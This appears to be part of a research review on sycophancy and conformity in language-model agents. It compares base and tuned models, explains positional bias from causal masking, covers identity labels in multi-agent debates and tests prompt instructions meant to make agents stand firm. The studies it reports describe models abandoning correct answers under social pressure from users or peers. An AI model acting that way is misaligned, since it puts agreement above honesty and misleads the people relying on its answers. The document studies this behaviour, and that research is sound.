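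Two studies of Qwen that seem to conflict agree about what happens when the wrong answer comes from the assistant role. Both found that the base model then gave way more than 90% of the time and that the tuned version gave way much less. They seem to conflict because Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base Qwen almost never gave way to peers in the user role, while Gupta and colleagues found it by far the most easily swayed of their base models. Qwen is also the base model most likely to understand a chat prompt. Gupta and colleagues point out that its developers used an earlier tuned model to write some of its pretraining data, but they couldn't test whether this explains its behaviour.

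If that is the reason, Qwen may be the one base model that the test measured properly, rather than an exception to a rule that base models hold firm. Its case also shows that a base model can pick up the effects of post-training from text that tuned models wrote.

Gupta and colleagues show how easily one stray cue can mislead a tuned model working in a chat format, which still matters in practice because most agents are models of this kind. Their findings are weaker evidence that the tendency to give way was absent before tuning. The activation tests have the same limitation, because a base model that can't make sense of a prompt probably won't represent the cue clearly either.

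### Truth margin and push

A flip rate also combines two things that post-training can change separately. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured them in 56 open models from six families, with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Each question had one true and one false option. The truth margin is how strongly a model favours the true one when there is no pressure:

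$$S_0 = \log P(\text{true}) - \log P(\text{false})$$

Pressure towards the false answer usually lowers this margin, and the amount by which it does so is the push. A model that starts on the right side flips when the push exceeds its truth margin. Suppose two small and two large models have these values, with only two possible answers:

| Hypothetical model | Truth margin | Push | Margin left | Probability of the true answer, before and after |
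|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 82%, then 62% |
| Small, tuned | 3 | 5 | −2 | 95%, then 12% |
| Large, base | 2 | 3 | −1 | 88%, then 27% |
| Large, tuned | 8 | 4 | 4 | 99.97%, then 98% |

Tuning increases both the margin and the push in the small and large models. In the small model, the push grows more than the margin, so the tuned version changes its answer where the base version kept it. In the large model, the margin grows more than the push, so the tuned version keeps its answer where the base version changed it.

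De Marez and colleagues found this kind of reversal in real models. They compared each model's worst flip rate under any type of pressure, and the tuned version had the lower rate in 17 of 23 pairs. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and the sixth was Qwen3-14B. Among pairs below 7 billion parameters, tuning typically raised the worst flip rate by 42 percentage points when it hurt and lowered it by only 9 when it helped. Above that size, tuning helped fairly consistently.

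On items that both the untuned and tuned versions of a model had answered correctly, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. The typical truth margin (how strongly a model prefers the true answer) rose by 10.75, while the push (how far pressure moves that preference) grew by 2.67. But tuned models express their preferences on a wider numerical scale, and relative to that scale there was no reliable difference in how far pressure moved the two versions. Most of the protection therefore came from a stronger preference for the truth, which was not specific to social pressure.

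The average benefit depends on the mix of models, and it is statistically uncertain when the 23 pairs are treated as the sample. The matched comparison also uses only 87 distinct questions. The evidence that the effect varies with size is stronger than the evidence for any single estimate of it.

The reversal can't by itself explain the conflict over base models, because both conflicting studies used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At that size, the results of De Marez and colleagues agree better with those of Kumarappan and Mujoo than with those of the other study. Margin and push help explain what may have gone wrong in that other study. A model biased toward the letter A by 5 units, whatever the question, has an apparent margin of 5 whenever A is correct. A modest push won't change its answer, even though the bias has nothing to do with which answer is correct.

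De Marez and colleagues avoided this problem by showing every question with the options in both orders. The preference for A then counts as +5 in one order and −5 in the other, so it averages to zero and the model fails the test for inclusion. They also gave tuned models a chat format and let base models continue plain text, so each kind answered in a format that suited it.

Whether a model gives way also depends on the strength of the pressure. A base model with a truth margin of 3 would hold against a stray cue with a push of 1 but give way to three persuasive peers with a push of 6. If two studies applied these different pressures, the difference in the model's flip rates would mainly reflect the studies' designs.

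Zhu and colleagues also compared base and tuned models without depending on the chat format. In a conversation written as plain text, up to nine participants gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn. Tuning reduced conformity in all four families they tested, by a large amount for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and a small amount for Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, which conformed little to begin with. In a separate test where a user stated a wrong belief, base Llama-3-8B abandoned its correct answer 63% of the time and the tuned version 25%.

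Most of the evidence suggests that base models already give way when they can answer in a format they handle well, and that tuning often makes models of 7 billion parameters or more somewhat steadier. However, SYCON Bench, a test of sycophancy over several turns, states in its abstract that tuning amplifies sycophancy, though De Marez and colleagues read its results as showing no clear effect.

### Which part of post-training matters

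Comparing a base model with a finished assistant can't show which step of post-training made the difference. OLMo-2's developers released the model at each stage, so researchers can compare the stages. Gupta and colleagues found that its flip rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample conversations. By then, the pattern in its activations that distinguished flips from kept answers was already close to that of the final model.

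The jump happened before any preference training, so the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe can't account for it. OLMo may have learned to defer from the sample conversations. But it also learned to read chat prompts at this stage, so the cues may have started to affect its answers only because it could now read them. Giving the base model the start of an answer to complete would help distinguish these explanations. The result comes from only one model, and others may not change at the same stage.

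Different kinds of post-training can also lead to different social behavior in models built from the same base model. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four models built from Llama-3.1-8B. One was Meta's assistant. Two were versions of Tülu 3, an open assistant, one trained on preferences and the other trained further with automatically checkable rewards. The fourth, R1-Distill, was trained on text written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

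In 1.6 million short exchanges, one model replied to a forum post and another replied to both. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the last paragraph of the second reply contained a hedge such as "perhaps" or "I think":

| First model to reply | Meta's assistant hedged | Tülu (preferences) hedged | Tülu (checkable rewards) hedged | R1-Distill hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 40% | 28% | 29% | 20% |
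| Tülu (preferences) | 34% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| Tülu (checkable rewards) | 35% | 24% | 23% | 16% |
| R1-Distill | 40% | 20% | 22% | 34% |

R1-Distill hedged about twice as often when it replied to another copy of itself as when it replied to either Tülu model. This 18-point difference was larger than any Zhang and colleagues found between comparable models from different families. The other three models' hedging rates varied by only 6 to 8 points depending on their partner.

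Hedging is an imperfect measure of giving way, since an agent can hedge and keep its answer, or drop its answer without hedging. The word list also agreed only moderately with a language model that judged the same replies. The study didn't include the untuned base model, so it can't show whether post-training created the sensitivity to partners or changed one that was already there. It does show that tuning has no single effect, so a group of agents built from one base model may behave less uniformly than the shared base suggests.

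### Giving way or repeating?

Even if base models do give way, they may only be repeating a letter that is already in the prompt. They could have learned to do that from ordinary text, in which names, table labels and program variables keep recurring, rather than from people who gave way to one another.

In some of the evidence, giving way looks very much like repeating text from the prompt. When Kumarappan and Mujoo removed the peers and left only "The correct answer is X", the tuned Llama gave way on 64% of questions, compared with 30% for "Three models agree the answer is X". The bare statement has no social content, but its wording is almost identical to the phrase the model had to complete at the end of the prompt. A tendency to repeat earlier text would therefore make the model more likely to give way to the bare statement.

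Conformity dropped substantially when Zhu and colleagues replaced the separate answers of all earlier participants with one sentence stating that everyone before the model had chosen B. That sentence gives the same information about the majority, so a model that weighed the number of opinions should have conformed about as much as before. In one example they examined, the model's attention had concentrated on the repeated answers rather than on how many participants there were. Attention to text doesn't prove that the text changed the answer, but the drop in conformity is better evidence that the repetition itself caused some of the conformity.

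Repetition alone can't explain why models give way, at least in tuned models. Llama gave way on 36% of questions when shown three unnamed arguments. Adding "Another AI model said the answer is X" raised this to 40%, while adding "3 out of 3 sources say the answer is X" raised it to 82%, although both sentences contain the answer letter just once. Adding "100 out of 100 sources", a stronger claim that didn't match the three arguments in the prompt, raised it only to 65%.

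Similarly, De Marez and colleagues found that models flipped 17% of the time when a user was very unsure of a wrong answer and 47% when the user was very sure. An expert's endorsement had an effect of 55%, compared with 21% for a majority opinion. When the prompt described a person's status but didn't name an answer, fewer than 1% of answers flipped. Models therefore rarely flip unless the prompt puts a wrong answer forward, and how often they flip then depends on who supports it and how confidently.

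These differences don't show how much of the sensitivity was present before post-training. Only a tuned Llama received the sentences about sources, and the rates for confidence and expertise are averages over base and tuned models. Trusting a confident expert, like following a majority, can be rational.

A better test would show base models the same wrong letter, equally often and in the same positions, in two kinds of text. In one, three people would give the letter as their answer to the question. In the other, it would appear in something irrelevant, such as a list of seat numbers. If the models chose the wrong answer equally often in both, they would be repeating the letter rather than deferring to the people. If they chose it more often when people had endorsed it, pretraining would have taught them something about whose answers to follow. Any remaining repetition could be learned from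 human text or result from the transformer's design, and comparisons with untrained networks may help separate these causes.

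## How can architectural causes be separated from inherited ones?

Even before training, a transformer can give early text more weight than late text because of how it passes information between positions. An agent that follows the first speaker may therefore do so because of a habit learned from human text, the network's design, or both. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed.

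### How an untrained network can favour early text

Language models of this kind use a causal mask, a rule that lets each position in the text draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model learning to predict the next word could copy that word from the text. The mask also means that the earlier a piece of text appears in a prompt, the more positions can draw on it.

Take a prompt with three positions, where each position gives equal attention to every position it can draw on. After one layer, position 3, where the model will write its answer, consists of one third of each. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but position 2 is by now half made of position 1, and position 3 is one third made of it. The share of position 1 is therefore

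$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac{11}{18}$$

Position 2 contributes 5/18 and position 3 only 2/18. After a third layer, positions 1, 2 and 3 contribute 85/108, 19/108 and 4/108. Nearly four fifths of the content comes from position 1, although no layer gives it extra weight.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even when attention is unequal, the first position also comes to dominate as the number of layers grows, whatever the text means. The proof relies on attention never giving a visible position a weight of exactly zero. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) adds that a position can lower its direct attention to an early one, but can't separate out the early content that has already reached it through the positions in between.

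Real models don't collapse onto the first position, because other parts of the design favour recent text. A residual connection keeps some of each position's existing content in place by adding it to what attention brings in. Positional encodings supply information about order, and the common ones tend to weaken attention to distant text. ALiBi applies a fixed penalty for distance. RoPE, which is more common, rotates the numbers that represent each position by an angle that depends on its place in the text.

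If the residual connection carries over half of each position's content at every layer, the three-position example changes considerably:

| Layers | Positions 1, 2 and 3, attention only | Positions 1, 2 and 3, half carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

The middle position now has the smallest share after two and three layers. This resembles "lost in the middle", a known weakness of language models in which they use information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at either end.

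Adding layers also shifts influence towards earlier text, even when the positional encoding favours recent text. For a distance penalty of strength *m*, Wu and colleagues calculate that after *t* layers the most influential text lies about $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. With *m* at 0.8, the value in their experiments, that is about 8 positions after 10 layers and 24 after 30.

*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) compares such calculations with measurements from ten pretrained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. Using three collections of text, the researchers measured how strongly the predicted next word responds to a small change at each position. The theory's average error, where 0 means the predicted and measured profiles match, was 0.62 with attention alone and 0.09 after adding residual connections of realistic strength.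 When the researchers strengthened or weakened attention relative to the residual connections, influence moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

Herasimchyk and colleagues took the strength of the residual connections from trained models, so the close fit doesn't show what the architecture does by itself. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, avoided this problem by measuring networks with random weights. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network already had the U-shaped profile over 2,048 tokens, and removing RoPE barely changed it. Untrained GPT-2 networks also had a U-shaped profile.

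Applied to a discussion, the theory has a less obvious consequence. The start of the prompt isn't the first speaker's message, because the instructions and the question usually come before it. Suppose these two and three agents' messages take up a fifth of a long prompt each, and the model starts its answer from one final token. With three layers and half the content carried over, Chowdhury's formula gives these shares:

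| Instructions | Question | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 19% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 13% |

The untrained network favors recent text only at the final token, which in a chat prompt normally belongs to the format and not to any speaker. Among the messages, it gives the earliest the most weight. Yet when *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* reordered replies that had already been written, small Qwen2.5 models followed the last ones. Those models use RoPE, which did not change how weight varied with position before training, so they probably learned to favor late replies. Consistent with this, Chowdhury found that a pretrained Qwen2 network had spread the emphasis on the final token back over the last 10% to 15% of the prompt.

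An untrained network can also favour particular answers. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and Wang (2026) found that untrained transformers gave some tokens probabilities orders of magnitude higher than others, whatever the input. These preferences depend on the network's random starting weights, and enough of them survives training to distinguish models that differ only in those weights. A preference shared by all copies of a model might therefore come from its starting weights, though a preference can be detectable without being strong enough to change an answer.

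### Four tests

| Test | What stays the same | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder a finished transcript | The model and the words of every message | If influence changes, the effect doesn't depend entirely on early speakers shaping later messages |
| Change the training | The architecture | If the effect appears without human text, it doesn't need inheritance. If it varies with the training, the architecture alone doesn't determine it |
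| Change the architecture | The training data | If the effect disappears, the data alone aren't enough to produce it |
| Change or remove the speakers' names | The model, the messages and their order | If influence changes, wording and position can't be the whole explanation |

Researchers can easily reorder a transcript, even when they can access a model only through prompts. But a trained model's response to order reflects both its architecture and its training, so reordering can't separate architectural causes from inherited ones. To do that, researchers need to build or retrain networks.

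### The same architecture with different training

Comparing an untrained network with its trained version is the simplest way to vary the training. In Chowdhury's Qwen2 network, the most influential position had about 100 times the influence of the least influential before training and about 1,000 times after. The U shape was already present before training on text, which deepened it.

Human text could cause the deepening if writers tend to put important information at the beginning and end. Chowdhury offers an architectural explanation instead. Middle positions also send back a weaker signal during training, so the network learns to use them more slowly. The comparison fits both explanations. It also measures influence, not decisions, because an untrained network produces gibberish and can't take part in a discussion.

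Researchers can better separate architectural causes from inherited ones by controlling the training data. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to read eight labelled items followed by a new item, then give the label of the item that matched it. Even when the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions during training, the networks did better when it came early, and this advantage grew with network depth. The order of the training data can't explain this bias, because matches were spread evenly across positions.

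The pattern changed when the training data had a positional bias. Networks with positional encodings learned to favour the first, middle or last position if the training matches were always there. They developed the U shape, a preference for both ends over the middle, only when the matches were split between the first and last positions. Training can therefore override the architecture's initial preference, at least in a network with two layers.

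Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, got similar results with ordinary language-model designs. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. The training task determined which positions the models favoured:

- Models that had to repeat the whole list, in any order, tended to start with its first items.
- Models that had to repeat only the last few items, between one and seven of them, recalled those nearest the end best.
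- GPT-2 models that learned both tasks together recalled the two ends better than the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but started from either end.

These lists contained no human conversation, so a model can learn a position effect without inheriting it. The effect depended on which items the task asked for. Training on ordinary text may have a similar effect, because the most recent words are often the most useful for predicting the next one. A model trained on human text could therefore come to prefer recent messages without copying anything that people do in groups.

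All of these experiments tested single networks on lists or documents. Zhang and colleagues came closer to a group test by studying four agents that shared a base model and differed only in post-training, but they measured hedging in very short exchanges. A fuller test would train one architecture on two versions of the same text, such as forum threads in their original order and the same threads with the replies shuffled to hide who had responded to whom. If agents trained on the shuffled threads followed the first speaker less, the original threads must have taught some of that habit. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a test on groups of agents, or the matching test that trains different architectures on the same text.

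### The same data with a different architecture

Salvatore and colleagues also gave the whole-list task to two other designs. A recurrent network, which reads a list item by item and keeps a running summary, favoured the first items, as GPT-2 had. T5, a transformer that reads the whole list in both directions before it answers, started from anywhere in the list about equally often. The data were the same, so the task alone can't explain the preference for early items, which seems to require reading in one direction as well.

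Reading in one direction isn't always enough to produce a primacy effect. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) gave networks up to 256 random numbers, then tested whether they could tell which numbers had been in the list. A state-space model, a newer design that also keeps a running summary, did best on the earliest numbers. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, did equally well throughout the list, although it too reads in one direction. Morita's networks had to recognise items rather than produce them, which may explain why the LSTM's results differed from those of Salvatore's recurrent network.

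Morita also argues that when transformers favour early text, the cause must be the data or the task, because the basic design has no sense of order without positional encodings. This holds only for transformers without a causal mask, because the mask also provides information about order. In Wu's experiments, networks with the mask but no positional encoding favoured the first position much more than networks with neither.

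Comparisons of finished models are harder to interpret. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested four transformers and three state-space or recurrent models on prompts of random tokens. In each prompt, one token appeared several times, followed by a different token each time, and then appeared once more at the end. The researchers measured which of those following tokens the model predicted next. Mistral, a transformer, favoured late ones and Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, favoured early ones, but the two kinds of architecture did not differ consistently. The models had learned from different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, but it does suggest that neither design forces a model to favour early or late tokens.

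### The same text with different names

A network has to learn what the phrase "your opinion" means. If changing only that label changes an agent's answer, training must be involved, although the result can't show whether the model learned to respond to the label during pretraining or post-training.

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed such labels from debates under the parallel protocol. Five copies of a model answered a question, and each then read one other agent's reply before answering again. The standard prompt showed the agent its own reply first, introduced by "This was your most recent opinion", and then the other agent's reply. The anonymous prompt called the two replies "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and put them in random order.

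Whenever the two answers differed, Choi and colleagues recorded how often the agent switched to the other's answer and how often it kept its own. They call the first rate minus the second Δ. In their model of the debate, an agent starts with a number of points, α, on each possible answer. Reading the replies adds *w* points to each of the two answers, and the agent then picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of all the points:

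$$\Delta=\frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}}-\alpha_{\text{own}})+(w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{own}})}{\text{all points after reading}}$$

Suppose an agent has 3 points on its own answer, 2 on the other agent's and 1 on a third option. With labels, it adds 1 point for its own reply and 3 for the other's. It then switches to the other agent's answer 50% of the time and keeps its own 40% of the time, so Δ, the switching rate minus the keeping rate, is +10 percentage points. Without labels, it adds 2 points for each reply, so it switches 40% of the time and keeps its answer 50% of the time, and Δ is −10 percentage points. The labels account for the difference of 20 percentage points, which Choi and colleagues call the identity bias coefficient.

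They tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond, the medical part of MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). Each cell gives Δ in percentage points, first with labels and then without:

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +12 / +3 | +15 / −16 | +26 / +1 | +17 / +9 |
| Mistral 7B | +1 / −8 | −8 / −7 | +4 / −6 | −30 / −16 |
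| Qwen2.5 7B | +39 / +6 | +44 / +3 | +51 / −3 | +12 / −10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +30 / +4 | +61 / +2 | +39 / +8 | +4 / −5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +4 / −4 | +24 / +4 | +18 / −7 | +19 / +11 |

With labels, Δ was higher in 18 of the 20 cases, so agents usually gave more weight to the other's reply when they knew which reply was their own. The effect was largest for Qwen2.5 32B on medical questions, where it switched in 80% of disagreements and kept its answer in 19%, compared with 51% and 49% without labels. Mistral was the exception, since labels made it more likely to keep its answer on arithmetic.

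The values without labels are small because of the design. The agents are copies of one model, and an anonymous prompt shows the same two replies in random order whoever wrote them, so an agent has no way to favour its own. On average it must switch as often as it stays. Larger values such as Llama's −16 are therefore probably noise, and some cells may rest on few disagreements. The rates for Qwen2.5 32B on arithmetic, for example, are consistent with as few as 55 disagreements. The useful evidence is how far the values departed from zero when the agents saw labels.

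Even that evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the standard prompt always puts the agent's own reply first and the other's second. A model that favours whatever it read last would also appear to defer to its peer, and Qwen2.5 7B may be doing this, given its preference for late replies. A cleaner test would keep the labels and randomise the order, or remove the labels and keep the order. Batra and colleagues provide better evidence that labels matter on their own. They found that identical text had a different influence when the prompt attributed it to the agent itself.

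Anonymity also affected which answers changed. With names removed, Qwen2.5 32B switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one 64% less often on the medical questions, but accepted a peer's correction only 15% less often. Accuracy still stayed about the same in most comparisons. Choi and colleagues prove that their model predicts this. If all the agents draw on the same beliefs, discussion doesn't change the expected probability of the right answer, and removing names adds no information that could raise it.

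The effect of the labels was larger in the second round than in the first. Choi and colleagues write that it can also compound as the number of peers increases, but in their own comparison, the coefficient fell on all four tests when Qwen2.5 7B faced four disagreeing peers instead of one. Giving the agents different personas also reduced the coefficient, from 58 to 39 points for Qwen2.5 32B on medicine.

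Removing names could make a group ignore its experts. To test this, the researchers gave Qwen2.5 7B agents personas that included a doctor and a general assistant. With the standard prompt, agents followed the doctor 52% of the time and the assistant 64%. Anonymity lowered both rates by a third. These results are very weak evidence about groups with a real expert, because the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant and the rates could come from counts as small as 12 out of 23 and 9 out of 14.

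### Splitting a first-speaker effect

A first speaker's advantage can come both from its message's position in the prompt and from its influence on what the other agents write. Reordering the messages in a finished transcript measures the effect of position, while rerunning the discussion in a different speaking order measures both effects together.

Suppose an experimenter runs many one-round discussions in which agent A speaks first, and many in which it speaks last. A fresh copy of the model reads each transcript and chooses the group's answer. The experimenter then moves A's message to the other end of each transcript, changes nothing else, and asks another fresh copy. These hypothetical figures show how often the reader chooses A's answer when the agents disagreed at the start:

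| Discussion | A's message at the start of the transcript | A's message at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A spoke first | 70% | 64% |
| A spoke last | 60% | 50% |

The full effect of speaking first is 70% minus 50%, or 20 points. In the discussions that A opened, moving its message to the end lowers the rate by 6 points. Those 6 points are the effect of position, and the other 14 are the effect of history, because the remaining agents wrote their messages after reading A's.

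The split is different if the experimenter starts from the discussions in which A spoke last. Moving A's message to the start gains 10 points, which leaves 10 for history. Both splits are valid, because position matters less when the other agents have already taken up A's view, so the effects of position and history depend on each other. The experimenter can average the two splits, which gives 8 points for position and 12 for history, but should report all four figures.

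The messages also need to make sense in both positions. If agent B writes "I agree with A" and A's message now comes after it, the reader may notice the inconsistency. Asking each agent to give an answer and reasons without mentioning the others mostly avoids this.

In this example, the parallel protocol would remove the part due to history in the first round, but the agents' readiness to follow A would still need an explanation.

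### Where an effect occurs and where it came from

Patching experiments can locate an effect inside a network, but they don't show what caused it. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced the peers' influence to a few middle layers, which helps anyone who wants to weaken it. Training sets the weights in every layer, and the architecture determines how all of them pass information on. The influence in those middle layers could therefore come from a habit learned from human threads, a habit learned from random lists, or a bias that was there before training.

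Many transformers have attention sinks, which are parts of the network that direct most of their attention to the first token, even when it means little. In Salvatore's models, disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the preference for early items but had no significant effect on the task that asked only for recent ones. The sinks are therefore part of how these models favour early items. The models had learned only from random nouns, so finding sinks behind a similar preference in a chat model wouldn't be evidence that the preference came from people.

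Different components can also produce the same behaviour in different architectures. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Bajaj and colleagues switched off the strongest induction heads in four transformers. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this reduced this kind of repetition more than switching off random heads. State-space models also repeat sequences, although they have no attention heads, and disabling 5% to 10% of their most relevant internal channels had a similar effect. If agents choose a letter partly because it keeps appearing in the prompt, induction heads may cause this in transformers, but other networks can do the same without them.

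### When both causes are needed

The search for a single cause may fail because architecture and training data interact. Wu and colleagues trained networks on data in which the answer was always first or last. Networks with a causal mask but no positional encoding learned to favour the first position and not the last, although both preferences were equally useful on that data, so the architecture limited what the networks could learn from it.

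Models may also inherit a positional preference from human writing. Wu and colleagues note that human attention favours the beginning and end of a sequence, and that writers often put important information there. A transformer trained on such text would learn a preference that its architecture already tends to produce, and its final behaviour would not show whether the preference came first from the architecture or the text.

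Interaction also makes it misleading to divide an effect into percentages. Suppose researchers trained four kinds of agents and measured the first speaker's advantage in each:

| Network | Trained on ordinary threads | Trained on shuffled threads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads in one direction | 20 points | 5 points |
| Reads in both directions | 3 points | 0 points |

Shuffling the threads removes 15 of the 20 points, and changing the architecture removes 17. Researchers who ran only the first comparison would attribute 75% of the effect to human text, and those who ran only the second would attribute 85% of it to the architecture. The two estimates add up to 32 points, more than the whole effect, because most of the advantage appears only when both causes are present.

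## Do instructions in the prompt remove these effects?

Developers who build on a finished model can't change its architecture or training data, but they can quickly add a sentence to its prompt. Researchers have tried telling agents to be open-minded, to think for themselves, to double-check their answers and to play the troublemaker. Every model in the experiments below dates from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

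An instruction can change what agents do without making their influence on one another more equal. Suppose agents adopt a senior agent's answer in 40% of disagreements and a junior agent's in 20%. A prompt that lowers these rates to 30% and 10% changes behaviour but leaves the gap at 20 points. A prompt that lowers only the senior agent's rate, to 25%, narrows the gap to 5 points. If both rates end up at 20%, the prompt has removed the gap in that test. A developer could rely on that result only if it also held for other models and other kinds of question.

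None of the prompts described so far has met that last standard. The best warning that Kumarappan and Mujoo tried worked much better against some ways of presenting a wrong answer than against others. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT agents to ignore rank, the agents became hard for anyone to persuade.

### Asking for an open mind

In the film *12 Angry Men*, eleven jurors are ready to convict a young man of murdering his father until the twelfth wins them over. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) replaced the jurors with agents. Each agent's prompt contained the evidence and one juror's job, prejudices, way of speaking and first vote. The agents voted every twelve turns. The program stopped the discussion when the jury was unanimous or when three votes in a row brought no change, which counted as a hung jury.

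In one condition, Ersoz added a line that told jurors to weigh all the evidence fairly, to accept sound counter-arguments and "not cling to your first instinct". In another, he left out the assigned first votes. The table shows the average number of vote changes in three juries:

| Prompt | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| No assigned first vote | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Open-minded line | 6.0 | 1.0 |

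The Llama juries asked to keep an open mind made 5, 5 and 8 changes, so the instruction probably changed their behaviour. It had no visible effect on GPT-4o. Ersoz attributes the contrast to GPT-4o's heavier training on human preferences, but the two models differ in many other ways. Testing his explanation would require models that share a base and differ only in their post-training. GPT-4o may also have been following a different part of its prompt, since the same text assigned most jurors a guilty vote and a set of prejudices.

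More vote changes don't mean better judgment. A juror who switches to "not guilty" and back counts as two changes. If twelve jurors tossed a coin at every vote, they would make about six changes between one vote and the next, as many as the open-minded Llama juries made in a whole deliberation. The experiment had no correct verdict to score the changes against. All six juries that received the line failed to agree, and the only verdict in 18 runs was an acquittal by a Llama jury without assigned first votes.

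Bilgin, As Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, did record the direction of change. They gave agents a "belief box", a list of statements in the prompt with a strength from 1 to 5 for each, and set the agents' open-mindedness to one of five levels. They describe the intended behaviour as

$$v' = v + \lambda a$$

Here $v$ and $v'$ are a belief's strength before and after an argument, $a$ is the argument's push, and λ is the agent's open-mindedness, between 0 and 1. If an argument pushes a belief of strength 5 down by 3, an agent with λ = 0.2 ends up at 4.4 and one with λ = 1 ends up at 2. Open-mindedness multiplies the push of every argument, good or bad, so it can't by itself give true claims an advantage.

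Bilgin and colleagues tested agents on 46 ethical cases from a debating game in which a judge had picked the better argument. As the open-mindedness setting rose, Llama 3.3 70B, Phi-4 and GPT-4o-mini agents all changed their beliefs more often. They switched more often both to the winning side and away from it, so the setting didn't make them more discerning.

An agent's description of itself didn't reliably predict how much it would change. At the highest setting, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 scored similarly for open-mindedness on a personality questionnaire (53 and 56 out of 100). But when four opponents argued against the winning side of an ethical case, Phi-4 agents abandoned that side 47% of the time, compared with 0.8% for GPT-4o-mini agents.

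The same study tested agents that held the correct answer to an MMLU question, again at the highest open-mindedness setting. One wrong opponent persuaded Llama agents 18.4% of the time, and three did so 15.0% of the time. The rate also fell for the other two models. Bilgin and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis that group size would matter, which did not specify a direction. The belief box may have offset the usual effect of a majority, because it stated the agent's own answer at full strength.

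In all three models, an agent persuaded its partner more effectively when its own belief box held the position it was arguing for at strength 5 rather than strength 1. A developer who writes strong convictions into one agent's prompt may therefore unintentionally give that agent more influence.

### Asking agents to stand firm

Other prompts are meant to make agents harder to sway. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, which introduced SYCON Bench, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason as a third person called Andrew. The idea comes from research on people who talk themselves through a problem using their own name instead of "I".

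In the debate part of the test, a model defends an assigned position while a user disagrees four times without giving a reason. In another part, the user's question contains a false assumption, and the user keeps insisting on it. The score is the average number of turns, out of five, before the model gives way:

| Model | Debate, ordinary prompt | Debate, third person | False assumption, ordinary prompt | False assumption, third person |
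|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 4.02 | 1.93 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 4.56 | 1.45 | 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.90 | 4.93 | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 4.40 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.83 | 2.92 | 3.04 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.74 | 2.92 | 3.43 |

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 63.8% in debates. This matches the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, which held out for 3.19 more turns out of a possible five. The larger models had little room to improve. The prompt had no consistent effect on whether models accepted false assumptions, although most of the models that accepted one could identify it as false when Hong and colleagues asked them directly.

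How well a prompt will work is also hard to predict from its meaning. An instruction to ignore the user's opinion made Llama-3.1-8B give way sooner in debates, after 1.76 turns instead of 2.44. A prompt that encouraged independent thinking also made DeepSeek-V3 give way sooner, after 3.27 turns instead of 4.16.

The pressure in this test comes from a user. The results may also apply to agents that receive their peers' messages in the user role, but Hong and colleagues didn't test that. The user in the debates never offers an argument, so standing firm is always the right response, and the test can't show whether the third-person prompt would also make a model ignore a good argument.

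Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested whether instructions help a model resist peer pressure. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 reasoning questions, and six scripted peers answer each one before the model does. In the "trust" version, the peers answer five earlier questions correctly and then get the current one wrong. In the "doubt" version, they get the earlier questions wrong and the current one right.

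Weng and colleagues first replaced the usual "helpful assistant" prompt with personas that encouraged independent thinking. Their main measure was the share of questions a model answered correctly alone that it still answered correctly in both versions. With the personas, Llama3-70B's share was 40.0%, up from 28.6%, and Qwen2-72B's was 68.6%, up from 57.6%. The personas reduced the peers' effect on both models, but much of it remained.

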